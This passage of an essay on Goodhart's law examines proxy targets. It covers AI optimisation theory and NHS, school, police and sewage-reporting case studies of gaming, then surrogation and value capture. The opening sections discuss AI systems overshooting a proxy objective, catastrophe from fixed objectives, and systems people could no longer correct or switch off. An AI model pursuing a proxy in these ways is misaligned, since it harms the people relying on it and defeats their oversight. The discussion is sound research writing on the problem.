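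Another approach is to keep the target but stop pursuing it before it does harm. This is easy in the ambulance example, and the timing need not be exact, since stopping at 3 hours or at 7 still achieves 98 percent of the best value. Under the conditions of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, stopping at the right time is hard, and stopping too late can do unlimited damage. Stopping too early loses only some of the gains, which is a reason to leave a wide margin.

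*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers of general-purpose AI systems need to limit optimisation, either by ending training early or by restricting what the model can represent. To find the point where optimisation turns harmful, they would have to know how the proxy differs from the real goal, but they use a proxy because they cannot write the real goal down.

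They go further and call the harmful case a plausible default, because a proxy for human preferences leaves out so much. This part of their argument is weaker. As they acknowledge, mathematicians have proved the results about tails only for particular families of distributions, and not knowing whether a tail is heavy does not show that it is. Their case for a margin, however, does not depend on harm being likely. A council that overshoots can count the deaths at the end of the year and lower its target. Maier and colleagues are worried about systems that people could no longer correct, for which even a modest chance of overshooting would justify stopping early. But developers who cannot locate the breaking point also cannot tell how wide the margin has to be.

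*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system with a fixed objective about outcomes causes catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. In the paper's example, a robot with a random, untrained controller falls over and is useless but harmless, while a superintelligent robot that perfectly pursued a random objective would rearrange the world into something unrecognisable.

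But they also prove that limiting the system's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. However, people reward outcomes because they hope a machine will find something they could not, such as a cure for cancer, and a limit strict enough to rule out strange and harmful strategies may also rule out some of those discoveries.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell looked for ways to keep optimising safely. If the machine leaves every unlisted feature unchanged, any gain on the listed features is a real gain, but nobody has a full list of what to leave alone. Alternatively, people can revise the objective as they go, always listing the features that matter most at that moment. The ambulance council would reward speed up to 5 hours and then switch to practice. This works only if people notice the change in time and can redirect the machine, and the machine does not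 waste resources. If it may waste resources, the only sure way to avoid a loss is to switch it off at once, which gains nothing.

Adding measures helps with some errors but not others. In the normal case, the expected goal is half of a single score, but two-thirds of the average of two independent scores and four-fifths of the average of four. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining measures as a direction for future work, but the method of combining them matters. If the employer in the table gave two tests, each with its own ten clerical slips, and averaged the scores, about twenty people would now rise to the top by mistake. Using each applicant's lower score would almost eliminate the problem, because someone would need two slips to benefit. It would also make the employer more likely to reject a good applicant if a clerk had mistakenly lowered one of their scores.

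Each extra measure costs money, and extra measures help little if they all leave out the same thing. No number of written tests will show how an applicant treats a frightened patient. If measuring practice costs money, a council could toss a coin at the end of each year to decide whether to pay its crew for speed or for practice. A crew that dislikes risk would split its hours evenly, because only an even split earns the same pay either way. But a crew with good reason to do more of one task would have to risk lower pay if the coin favoured the other.

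Finally, one can choose at random among the good options instead of taking the top one. *Embedded Agency* argues that typical options stay within the range where the measure works, while optimising too hard leads outside it. An employer with ten posts could draw lots among the top 10 percent of applicants. The average quality of those hired would be 0.95, compared with 0.50 if the employer took the ten highest scorers. Clerical slips affect one applicant in a thousand, so even if every affected applicant reached the top tenth, they would make up one in a hundred of that group.

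This safer method gives the employer a worse hire on average whenever the measure is sound. If a thousand people apply and errors are normally distributed, as in the one-half rule, the top scorer has an expected quality of about 2.3, while someone drawn at random from the top 10 percent has only 1.2. The method also assumes that most ordinary options are safe, and its small risks add up with repeated use. An employer who fills a hundred posts this way will probably still hire at least one person because of a clerical slip.

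## Do numerical targets harm the services they are meant to improve?

Rewarding ambulance crews for speed can help or harm patients, depending on how much the crews neglect the rest of their work, and no formula can predict this for a real health service. Researchers have therefore had to compare countries or schools that came under a target with similar ones that did not. They have found that some targets seem to have saved lives, while officials met others by falsifying records, sometimes within the same health service.

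### English hospitals and "targets and terror"

In the early 1990s the National Health Service (NHS) judged its local health authorities by a "purchaser efficiency index", which measured how much approved activity they bought for each pound. John Appleby of the King's Fund, a health charity, recalls in *Take aim at NHS targets* that it led to "perverse incentives, gaming and straight lying". Some authorities bought more of whichever operations raised the index most.

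From 2001, Tony Blair's government gave NHS organisations in England star ratings based on about 50 measures, of which a few key targets counted most. It published the ratings, and managers of low-scoring hospitals risked losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's measured is what matters*, called this "targets and terror" and compared it with Soviet planning. They examined both the improvements that services reported and the evidence of gaming, by which they meant meeting a target without serving its purpose, or neglecting work that no target covered.

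| Target | What services reported | How some of them met it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients leave accident and emergency (A&E) within four hours | The share staying longer fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent in spring 2004 | Kept patients in ambulances outside; cancelled operations and brought in extra staff for the weeks that counted |
| Ambulances reach 75 percent of life-threatening calls within 8 minutes | Some services managed only 40 percent in 1999–2000; the worst reached nearly 70 percent in 2002–03 | A third of services "corrected" some times to under 8 minutes |
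| Nobody waits more than 12 months for planned admission | By March 2003 almost nobody did | Auditors found deliberate misreporting at 3 of the 41 hospital trusts they checked |

In ambulance records, the number of calls should decline fairly smoothly as response times lengthen. Some services instead had a spike at 8 minutes, which suggested to inspectors that staff had shortened the recorded times of calls that took between 8 and 9 minutes. Some of the worst harm came from neglecting work that no target covered. One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, and 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

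Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew how much of the improvement was real, because nobody systematically audited the figures. But a national patient survey provides evidence that hospitals did not control. In 2004–05, 77 percent of patients surveyed said they had left A&E within four hours, up from 69 percent two years earlier. Hospitals reported 96 percent for 2004–05. Unless patients had begun to remember their waits differently, waits did get shorter, though probably by less than hospitals reported.

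In *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* (2009), Gwyn Bevan answered "no" and argued that the targets had brought real improvements in care. This is consistent with his earlier paper, because a hospital can shorten its waits and also exaggerate the reduction.

### England compared with Scotland

English hospitals had to cut their longest waits for planned treatment from 18 months in 2001 to 6 months by the end of 2005. Scotland had shared England's health policy until 1999, when it gained control of its own health service, and it did not copy the English regime. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) therefore uses Scotland as a comparison. It draws on hospital records from 1997 to 2004 to measure how much more waits for planned treatment changed in England than in Scotland after 2000.

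Relative to Scotland, the average wait fell by 13 days. The longest waits fell most, with the wait that only one patient in ten exceeded falling by 55 days. English hospitals admitted 11 percent more patients for planned care, with no fall in emergency admissions. Death rates within 30 days of admission also fell relative to Scotland, including for heart attacks. Shorter waits for planned surgery can hardly have saved people with heart attacks, so something else was probably improving in England too. Still, there was no sign that shortening waits had made care worse.

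Propper and colleagues then looked for gaming by comparing English hospitals. A hospital under heavy pressure, with many patients about to exceed the limit, admitted about 400 more patients each quarter than one under little pressure. It also removed about 180 more people from its list and suspended about 70 more, which stopped the official count of their waiting time. They concluded that this was either better management of the lists or too small a change to affect patients' health.

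This conclusion is more convincing for the suspensions than for the removals. Propper and colleagues measured each wait from the decision to admit a patient until the admission, so suspending a patient could not shorten it. But patients whom a hospital removed from its list and never treated are missing from both the waiting times and the death rates. The researchers acknowledge that some of these patients may have been worse off.

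*Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008), by the same team, found that England did better on both published and unpublished data, though the size of its advantage differed between them. Ambulance services across the UK had the same 8-minute target, but only England tied it to star ratings. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) found that only England met the target. Part of that success was false, because a third of English services had altered some response times, but the comparison still suggests that a target without consequences changes little.

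### Did the four-hour target save lives?

Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, studied 24.7 million visits to 184 English emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013. They could not compare hospitals with and without the four-hour target, because it covered every hospital and no systematic records of waits exist from before it. However, far more patients left just before four hours than expected from the other waits. They fitted a smooth curve to waits well away from the deadline to estimate when patients would have left without the target. The target shortened affected patients' stays by 21 minutes on average, and by 59 minutes for those it moved from after the deadline to before it.

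Deaths are harder to compare because sicker patients tend to stay longer. Suppose that, without a target, 2 percent of patients who leave in the fourth hour die within a month, as do 4 percent of those who leave later. If the target brings enough later patients into the fourth-hour group to make up half of it, the mixing alone should raise that group's death rate to 3 percent. If the actual rate is 2.7 percent, the target has saved three of every thousand patients in the group.

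Deaths within 30 days were 0.4 percentage points, or 14 percent, lower than mixing alone would predict, and deaths within a year were 3.1 percent lower. Gruber and colleagues estimate that 17,800 people survived for at least 30 days in 2012–13 because of the target. Doctors also ordered more tests and admitted more patients. Many of the extra admissions were apparently made just to meet the deadline, since they led to little further treatment. Costs rose by about 5 percent.

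Two comparisons suggest that shorter waits, rather than the extra admissions, saved these patients. Patients with the most dangerous conditions had the largest cuts in waiting and the largest falls in deaths, but no more extra admissions than other patients. When wards were crowded, hospitals made fewer extra admissions but saved about as many people. In a summary for the economics site VoxEU, the researchers accept that this does not prove the cause.

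Their estimate assumes that hospitals did not choose which patients to hurry, and did not delay people who would have left within three hours. Several tests supported both assumptions. The hurried patients had slightly worse medical histories than expected, but this would make the estimate too low. Hospitals could also have created the spike by recording false times. Invented times tend to favour certain final digits, and a check for this pattern suggested that less than 1 percent of records were wrong. The estimate leaves out anything the target had already changed by 2011, such as staffing and computer systems.

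Other evidence links long waits to deaths. HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission* describes a study of more than 5 million English patients from 2016 to 2018 that found one extra death for every 82 people who waited six to eight hours for admission.

Deaths can fall across the country while care in one hospital is terrible. Patients at Stafford Hospital, in the English Midlands, suffered serious neglect between 2005 and 2009. Robert Francis, the barrister who led the public inquiry, reported in 2013 that the hospital's managers had put waiting targets, balanced accounts and greater independence from government ahead of acceptable care.

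### The target and the league tables in 2025 and 2026

The target is now for 95 percent of patients to leave A&E within four hours. The National Audit Office's *NHS A&E performance improvements are smaller and slower than hoped for*, published in September 2026, reports that the NHS has not met the target since 2013–14, though performance has improved slowly since 2022–23. The share of patients who wait 12 hours or more has tripled since before the pandemic. Official statisticians found that these patients were twice as likely to die within 30 days as people who waited two hours.

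The four-hour target gives a hospital no reason to hurry a patient who has already waited longer than that, since a five-hour wait and a fifteen-hour wait count the same. A government can also choose how to present the figures. NHS England's *Busiest summer ever for NHS but A&Es see record numbers* (2026) announced a record number of patients seen within four hours. Annual visits have risen by 6.5 million since 2011–12, so the number of patients seen in time can reach a record while their share of all patients stays well below 95 percent.

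In September 2025 NHS England began ranking hospital trusts in quarterly public league tables. The scores combine waits for A&E, surgery and cancer treatment with other measures, and a trust that runs a deficit cannot reach the top two of the four groups. The tables count 12-hour waits as well as four-hour ones, which gives hospitals a reason to attend to patients who have already waited more than four hours. The government also set lower interim targets on the way to the 95 percent four-hour target, with 78 percent due by March 2026 and 82 percent by March 2027.

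It is too early to tell whether the tables have helped or harmed patients. The Institute for Government's *Performance Tracker 2026* (2026) judges that NHS performance has stabilised, but that the government's competing demands make it unlikely to achieve any of its goals. The National Audit Office suggests that full wards may be slowing A&E. If so, pressure on emergency doctors can have only a limited effect, because they cannot move patients to wards that have no free beds.

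### Cheating teachers and the long-run effects of school ratings

In 1996 Chicago began to make pupils with low test scores repeat a year and to put weak schools on probation. *Rotten Apples* (2003), by Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt, investigates how many teachers responded by changing their pupils' answers. It checks test papers from the city's elementary schools between 1993 and 2000 for two signs of cheating. One is a class whose scores rise sharply one year and fall back the next, since real learning usually lasts. The other is an unusual pattern of answers. Pupils might get hard questions right and easy ones wrong, or many might give the same answers to a run of questions because a teacher in a hurry filled in the same block on several papers.

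Strange answers and a leap and fall in scores can each appear by chance, but in honest classes the two should be largely unrelated. Jacob and Levitt found this pattern in most classes, but those with the strangest answers were much more likely to show a leap and a fall. From this excess they estimated that cheating took place in at least 4 to 5 percent of classes each year. The true figure was probably higher, because the method misses careful cheats. Cheating became more common in low-scoring classes after 1996.

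Some teachers cheated, but the same pressure might also have made others teach better. *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (David Deming, Sarah Cohodes, Jennifer Jennings and Christopher Jencks, 2016) tested this by following Texas pupils into adulthood. In the 1990s Texas rated high schools largely by how many pupils passed a state exam, and it raised the minimum pass rate by five percentage points each year. A school could therefore be safe from a low rating with one year group and at risk of one with the next, which let the researchers compare pupils at the same school who had faced different levels of pressure.

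Pupils scored higher in the exam when their school risked the lowest rating. They were later more likely to have completed a four-year degree, and at age 25 they earned about 1 percent more. Pupils at schools close to a higher rating gained nothing overall, and the low-scoring pupils among them ended up with less education and lower earnings. Schools close to a higher rating seem to have moved more of their weakest pupils into special education, where their scores did not count. A likely reason is that a school near the bottom had too many failing pupils to exempt and had to teach them, whereas a better school could raise its rating by exempting a few.

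Wales stopped publishing school league tables in 2001, but England did not. In a 2013 article, Simon Burgess, Deborah Wilson and Jack Worth found that Welsh pupils' exam results at 16 then fell behind those of English pupils by the equivalent of nearly two grades in one subject. But league tables rank schools on those same exams, so this result is weaker evidence about education than the Texas earnings.

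### Crimes that the police did not record

Police officers can lower crime figures immediately by not recording crimes. For *Crime-recording: making the victim count* (2014), the police inspectorate for England and Wales checked thousands of reports from the public across all 43 forces. The police had failed to record about 19 percent of the crimes they should have, or more than 800,000 a year. They had missed 26 percent of sexual offences and 33 percent of violent offences. Inspectors also reviewed 3,246 cases where officers had recorded a crime and later cancelled it. They judged 664 of the cancellations wrong, including more than 200 in rape cases.

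Targets were only part of the cause. Inspectors also blamed poor training, weak supervision and heavy workloads. The government had abolished national police targets in 2010, though many forces kept their own. But in a survey of officers and staff, 39 percent of those who decided whether to record crimes said that performance and other pressures were distorting their decisions.

Later inspections found that recording had improved, to about 92 percent of crimes by 2021–22. Recorded violence more than doubled in the years after 2014, while the Crime Survey for England and Wales, in which people report their own experiences of crime, showed no such rise. A minister who judged forces by recorded crime would have punished them for recording it more fully.

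### Do fewer sewage spills mean cleaner rivers?

In March 2026 the British government welcomed a 35 percent fall in sewage spills in England during 2025. Leek (2026), in *There's No Such Thing as Society in the Objective Function*, objects that the measure used, spills per storm overflow, depends on rain and does not measure whether rivers are clean.

Many English sewers carry rainwater and sewage in the same pipe. When heavy rain fills the pipe, a storm overflow releases the mixture into a river or the sea so it does not back up into homes. Suppose an overflow spills on every day with more than 10 millimetres of rain. If there are 40 such days one year and 25 the next, its spills fall by 37.5 percent even if the water company has done nothing to reduce them.

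The Environment Agency, which regulates pollution in England, publishes the totals each year.

| Year | Spills | Average per overflow | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 372,533 | 29 | 2.67 million |
| 2022 | 301,091 | 23 | 1.75 million |
| 2023 | 464,056 | 33 | 3.61 million |
| 2024 | 450,398 | 32 | 3.61 million |

England had a drought in 2022, and the agency attributed that year's fall in spills largely to dry weather, not to the companies. Spills then rose by more than half in 2023, one of the wettest years on record. In 2025 England had its driest spring for more than a century. A 35 percent fall from the 2024 average would leave about 21 spills per overflow, not far below the figure for 2022. Companies may have made some progress, but only a comparison of years with similar rainfall would show how much.

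Even adjusted for rain, the spill count would not measure water quality. The agency counts everything a pipe releases in its first 12 hours as one spill, and each later 24-hour period with any release as one more, so a ten-minute release and a 12-hour release both count as one spill. Between 2023 and 2024 the number of spills fell by 3 percent while the total hours hardly changed. The campaign group Surfers Against Sewage counts hours instead, and Morning Star's *Water companies have breached official guidance on discharging sewage* (2026) reports its total of 117,001 hours near popular swimming sites between mid-May and 21 July. But hours do not measure how much sewage came out or how far the river diluted it.

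Spills are also only one source of pollution. Wakeham (2024), then the Environment Agency's director of water, noted in *World Rivers Day* how much public attention storm overflows receive. The agency's figures link farming to problems in about 40 percent of bodies of water and the water industry to just over a third. Much of the industry's share comes from treated waste water, which flows into rivers every day and never counts as a spill.

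Leek traces the choice of measures to the law. She sorted the duties of Britain's utility regulators by subject and rank, using both the statutes that set them up between 1984 and 1993 and the current versions. Only 2 of the 18 original primary duties concerned society, by which she means the environment, safety and vulnerable customers. The rest concerned prices, competition, efficiency and company finances. Society appeared in 9 of the 10 weakest duties, which a regulator need only "have regard to". After decades of amendments, 6 of the 21 primary duties concern society. The general duties of Ofwat, the economic regulator of water, include making sure that companies can finance themselves, but do not contain the words "river", "pollution" or "sewage".

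A simple count of Ofwat's primary duties treats them all as equally important. Parliament also made a different regulator responsible for protecting rivers, so Ofwat's duties alone do not show that the law neglects rivers. But those duties matter when aims conflict. A company that wants to build bigger storm tanks needs Ofwat to let it charge customers for them. The Water Industry Act 1991 requires Ofwat to further conservation, but only as far as is consistent with its general duties, which supports Leek's point about rank.

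She also argues that the objective matters more than who owns the company, and that governments get stuck in a "patch loop" of adding rules without changing the objective. In November 2026 the House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee's *Reforming the water sector* called for national water quality targets and better checks on the data that companies supply.

Water quality targets would need those checks. Ofwat found in 2019 that Southern Water had deliberately misreported how its treatment works performed. Staff had used tankers to remove waste water so that none was flowing when samples were due. The company agreed to pay £126 million in penalties and customer rebates. Problems with companies' reports continue. *England's water companies in the first half of 2026* (Heath, 2026) describes an analysis that found more than 50,000 spills in those six months that companies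 had reported outside the legal time limit.

### Why some targets worked better than others

| Target | How close is the number to the purpose? | Who could change it without doing the work? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four hours in A&E | Close, since long waits endanger patients | Hospitals, with some difficulty by 2011 | Fewer deaths, higher costs |
| Waits for planned treatment | Fairly close | Hospitals, by removing patients from lists | Shorter waits, some removals |
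| Chicago test scores | Moderately close | Teachers who handled the papers | Cheating in at least 4 to 5 percent of classes |
| Texas, avoiding the lowest rating | Moderately close | Schools, but they had too many weak pupils to exempt | More degrees and higher earnings |
| Texas, winning a higher rating | Moderately close | Schools, by exempting a few weak pupils | Low-scoring pupils worse off |
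| Recorded crime | Distant, since a fall can mean less crime or less recording | Any officer | About 19 percent of crimes missing |
| Sewage spills | Distant, since the count follows rain | Companies, which supply the data | Lower count in a dry year, effect on rivers unknown |

When a measure is close to its purpose, even people who care only about meeting it can do good. An A&E doctor who hurries a patient through only to meet the deadline still gets that patient treated sooner. But a police officer who cares only about the crime figures can lower them by leaving a crime unrecorded, which does nothing for the victim.

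In Texas, the same exam helped pupils in one group of schools and harmed them in another, so how closely the exam matched its purpose does not explain the results. The difference seems to have been how easily a school could raise its rating without teaching. Schools with no easy way to shed pupils raised both scores and later earnings, although Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of a worker with several tasks predicts neglect of whatever a measure leaves out.

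Higher stakes seem to increase both real effort and gaming. English ambulance services, which had star ratings, improved but also altered their records. Services elsewhere in the UK had the same 8-minute target without star ratings and missed it. In Chicago, cheating increased when scores began to matter more. Lowering the stakes may therefore reduce both the gaming and the improvement.

Money also mattered. NHS budgets grew quickly in the early 2000s, which Propper and colleagues suggest made it easier for hospitals to reorganise their work. A hospital with no spare beds may be able to meet a target only by manipulating its figures. There are only a few cases, however, and the services differed in many other ways, so comparing them cannot show how much each factor contributed.

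### What audits and redesigned targets achieved

Chicago tested Jacob and Levitt's method in 2002, when the head of the city's schools let them choose about 120 classes to sit another test under outside supervision. On the retest, classes whose teachers they suspected of cheating lost more than a year's worth of progress. Classes with equally large gains but no strange answers kept nearly all of theirs, so the method could tell good teachers from cheats. The city dismissed some of the teachers. Levitt and Stephen Dubner write in *Freakonomics* (2005) that cheating fell by more than 30 percent the following year, but some teachers may only have learned to cheat more carefully.

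Police may record crime less accurately when audits stop. Until 2007 the Audit Commission, a public spending watchdog, checked how forces recorded crime. Over the next five years recorded crime fell about twice as fast as the Crime Survey's estimate for similar offences. Other changes may have contributed, but recording improved once inspectors began checking again in 2014, which makes it more likely that the audits mattered.

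Bevan and Hood recommended regular audits, site visits and some randomness in how the government checks its targets. They compared this with speed cameras, which slow drivers down even when only some of them work. A police force or hospital that does not know which records an inspector will open has to keep all of them reasonably honest. The Environment Agency takes a different approach. Its *Anglian Water EPA data report 2025* (2026) includes a measure of how far the company reports its own pollution incidents, which gives the company less reason to hide them.

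England replaced its 8-minute ambulance target in 2017. Under the old rule, dispatchers had sent several vehicles to one call, or a motorcycle to someone who needed a lift to hospital, because any arrival stopped the clock. The new system gives them more time on most calls to find out what is wrong before the clock starts. It judges services by their average response time and by how quickly they reach nine patients out of ten, so a patient who has already waited 8 minutes still counts. Researchers at the University of Sheffield monitored trials covering more than 14 million calls and found no evidence that the extra questions harmed patients. But the new target did not add ambulances or hospital beds. In December 2022, when crews were queuing outside full hospitals, people with suspected strokes and heart attacks waited more than 90 minutes on average, against a target of 18.

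## Do people come to mistake the measure for the purpose?

Much of the evidence about targets concerns people who knowingly falsify records, such as a clerk who changes an ambulance's response time from 8 minutes 20 seconds to 7 minutes 50. The clerk knows how long the patient really waited, so this evidence cannot show that people mistake measures for purposes, as critics of optimisation often suggest. That is a separate claim about what people believe and want.

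### Three reasons to chase a number

Suppose a head teacher spends the whole spring term drilling her pupils for a state test. Her lessons would look the same whichever of these reasons she had.

| Her reason | What she believes | What she would do if nobody counted the test |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing manipulation | The drilling does nothing for pupils but earns her a bonus | Stop, and look for another way to earn it |
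| Reluctant compliance | The drilling harms pupils, but the school would close without it | Go back to teaching the whole subject |
| Substitution | A high score is what a good education amounts to | Carry on drilling |

Critics who say people confuse the measure with the purpose are describing the last row. The best evidence of this confusion is what people do once the number stops affecting their pay or jobs. Even that can mislead, because a teacher may keep drilling her students simply because she already has the lesson plans.

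In American legal education, some people seem to have complied reluctantly with a measure, and others to have substituted it for the purpose. *Value Capture*, by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024), draws on a study by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder of law schools after the magazine *US News and World Report* began to rank them. Some schools had specialised in serving poor communities or training activists, which the ranking formula did not count. Schools that kept to such missions fell in the rankings and quickly lost donations and applicants, so most schools gave up these missions. Their administrators may have regretted this. But most applicants, judging by their online discussions, seemed to care about the rankings themselves and wanted to attend the "best" school on the list.

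The evidence that applicants mistake the measure for the purpose is weaker than it looks, because employers also read the rankings. An applicant may want the highest-ranked school because it would help them get a good job.

### Merton on rules that become ends

Robert Merton described how substitution could happen in *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940). A large office needs its officials to act predictably, so it trains them to follow rules and rewards them with steady promotion and a pension. It also encourages a stronger attachment to the rules than the work needs, as a margin of safety. Over time, officials transfer their loyalty from the aims of the rules to the rules themselves, until "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". Merton called this the displacement of goals. It does little harm in ordinary cases, because following the rule also serves the aim, but it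 does harm in cases that the people who wrote the rule did not foresee.

Merton's example was Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian who piloted the American explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen applied for American citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence. Officials ruled that he had broken his residence by going to Antarctica, even though he had travelled on an American ship with an American expedition. They said they had no authority to treat Byrd's base as American soil.

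The ruling defeated the purpose of the residence test, which was presumably to check an applicant's ties to the country. But an official who thought the result absurd could have given the same explanation, because deciding who owned part of Antarctica was beyond his powers. The story is therefore as consistent with reluctant compliance as with displaced goals. Merton offered it as an illustration and ended his article by asking for empirical studies.

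### Experiments on surrogation

The accounting researchers Choi, Hecht and Tayler later studied this in *Lost in Translation* (2012). They used "surrogation" to mean managers acting as though a performance measure were the strategy it represents. In two experiments, people paid on a single measure of a strategic aim were more likely to surrogate than people paid on several measures of it. The researchers drew their explanation from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick, who argued that people faced with a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing.

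Surrogation, or mistaking a measure for what it is meant to measure, is hard to detect when people's pay depends on the measure. Suppose a company wants satisfied customers and measures satisfaction with a survey. A manager can pay for faster phone lines, which the survey covers, or for better repairs, which it leaves out but customers care about more. If her bonus depends on the survey, the bonus alone could explain why she chooses the phone lines. If she chooses them on a fixed salary, or sincerely reports that they will satisfy customers more, she may have mistaken the survey score for customer satisfaction.

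*The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation* (Akinyele, 2019) reports an experiment in which 80 people recruited online read a short case about a company and made decisions as its managers. Those on performance pay surrogated significantly more than those on fixed pay. But participants' earnings depended partly on their decisions, so some of them may have understood the strategy and wanted the money. Akinyele also varied whether the company had a controlling or a flexible culture and found no significant difference, but with about 40 people under each culture, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one.

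*Surrogation*, a later paper on measurement and mental effort, provides stronger evidence. It reports that managers surrogate even when a measure is merely present and nobody is paid on it, so a wish for a bonus cannot explain the effect. The paper also supports the theory that surrogating takes less effort than keeping the measure and the strategy apart. Brain scans fit this theory. *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* reports that regions which respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones were also more active when people read about measures than when they read about strategic objectives. However, someone can find a survey score easier to picture than customer satisfaction and still know the difference.

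Paying people on several measures reduced surrogation in the 2012 experiments, though this may help less when a few of the measures count most, as in the English hospitals' star ratings. In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), the same researchers found that managers surrogated less when they had chosen the strategy themselves. Discussing the strategy without choosing it did not reduce surrogation, so merely consulting managers may do little to reduce it.

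GovExec's *When Performance Goals Backfire* (2019) quotes Tayler and a co-author as saying that in any organisation with performance metrics, "surrogation is probably already happening". That may be right, but the experiments show the direction of the effect better than its size in a real workplace. A participant who learned a made-up company's strategy a few minutes ago can easily lose sight of it, whereas a nurse has spent years learning what her hospital is for and sees patients who remind her of it. But she may also have spent years filling in the hospital's returns, which no short experiment can reproduce.

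### Value capture

Nguyen's relative went on a long European holiday with two friends who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. The friends refused to go to the opera because it involved too little walking, and they cancelled dinners when they had not taken enough steps that day. Nguyen doubts they ever decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

He calls this *value capture*. It happens when a person or group adopts a value from outside without adapting it to their own circumstances, and that value comes to dominate their decisions in some part of life. The value is usually a simplified version of one they already held or were still developing. Using a proxy does not always lead to capture. For example, a woman who aims for 10,000 steps a day is not captured if she asks every few months whether she feels any healthier and would drop the target if she didn't.

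Value capture partly overlaps with surrogation. An academic may sincerely say that she values wisdom while judging each of her articles by its citation count. Nguyen calls this "application capture", and it closely resembles what the accountants studied. But he also describes people who enter a career for joy and end up caring only about money. They may still understand that money is only a proxy for joy, but they now want money instead.

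Nguyen objects to capture mainly because large institutions need measures that fit individual people badly. He takes an example from the historian Theodore Porter. The English once measured land in hides, a hide being enough land to support a family. It was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, and only local people could say how large it should be. A distant official could check an acre much more easily, but acreage is a poor guide to how many people the land can feed. Student grades are similar. A teacher's written comments can suit each pupil's aims, but an admissions office cannot sort thousands of them in a spreadsheet.

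A person who adopts such a measure as a value therefore adopts a value designed for administrators. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he first tried to move up the standard difficulty scale, which made him miserable. He then started looking for interesting climbs and trying to do them gracefully, and came home restored. He argues from cases like this that people live better when they can adjust their values in response to experience, and users can't adjust the formula inside a Fitbit.

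Groups that set their own targets have a milder form of the problem. Nguyen joined a campaign to defend the humanities at his university, and its members agreed to seek 5 percent more academic posts and a more racially diverse faculty. He also wanted to ask for creative work, but nobody could think of a way to track it over the years.

Nguyen calls value capture well documented, and one of his best cases involves no payment. The United Nations ranks countries by a Human Development Index, which it published with a long report on how much the index oversimplifies. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, governments largely ignored the report and became very keen to rise in the ranking, though no reward depended on it. This resembles the experiment in which people surrogated without pay. But a government can also gain prestige from a high rank, and a minister who wants good headlines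 may know full well that the index oversimplifies.

### Goals and purposes in games

In his book *The Score* (2026), Nguyen asks why scores can be delightful in games and dispiriting at work. He answers partly by distinguishing goals from purposes. The goal of a game is what players try to do while playing, such as collecting the most points. Their purpose is why they play, which might be to spend a good evening with friends. A player who comes last can still have had a good evening, and she probably had it because she was trying to win.

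So pursuing a number wholeheartedly need not be a mistake, even when the number has no value in itself. The players take up the goal for two hours and then drop it, and afterwards they can judge whether the game was any good by a standard unrelated to who won. If it was dull, they can choose another. A lecturer whose promotion depends on citations cannot drop the goal after two hours, and she may never ask whether pursuing it was worthwhile.

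### What shared scores are good for

The most practical objection to Nguyen is that strangers need simple targets to work together. Governments that want to limit climate change have to agree on something they can all check, such as tonnes of carbon dioxide. Nguyen accepts this and says the same of vaccination. He recommends "value federalism", by analogy with countries that make some laws nationally and others locally. People would share precise targets where cooperation matters most and keep their own ideas of fitness, music or family life. This seems sensible, but it leaves open difficult cases such as education, which is personal but also has to give distant employers some idea of what a school-leaver can do.

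Scores also help people hold the powerful to account. Managers at Stafford Hospital put targets ahead of care. Another measure helped to expose them when high death rates among emergency patients led the national regulator to open an investigation in 2008. If the hospital had been free to tailor its own standard of success, its managers could have explained the deaths away. However, a regulator can investigate a death rate without any nurse adopting it as her idea of good nursing. The objection therefore strongly supports measuring and publishing scores, but gives much less support to value capture.

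Other people may think about the simpler value and prefer it. Many Fitbit owners bought one because they wanted a clear target to get them out of the house. Nguyen replies that capture can be harmful even when people consent, because the value may still fit them badly. But he judges fit by how their lives go. If a man has counted steps for ten years, feels well and is never bored, there is no reason by that test to think he has chosen badly.

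People can also cheat themselves by tailoring a value. Nguyen jokes that he drinks cocktails before six only when he "really, really, really" needs one, as an example of a policy that works for him but could never work for an institution. A fixed weekly limit on drinks takes no account of anyone's personality, which makes it useful when someone is tempted to make an exception.

### Mathematicians and solved problems

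During 2026, AI systems began to solve major open problems in mathematics. In September, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, including himself, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Howlett (2026) reported in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that this came a week after one of the most famous of these problems was solved. More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within about a week.

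The medallists wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of "conceptual understanding and insight". A solution to a famous problem used to be a reliable sign that someone had found new ideas. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify those ideas, often for years, until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists complained that AI companies treat problems as benchmarks and rush to announce solutions before anyone has isolated the new methods or credited earlier work.

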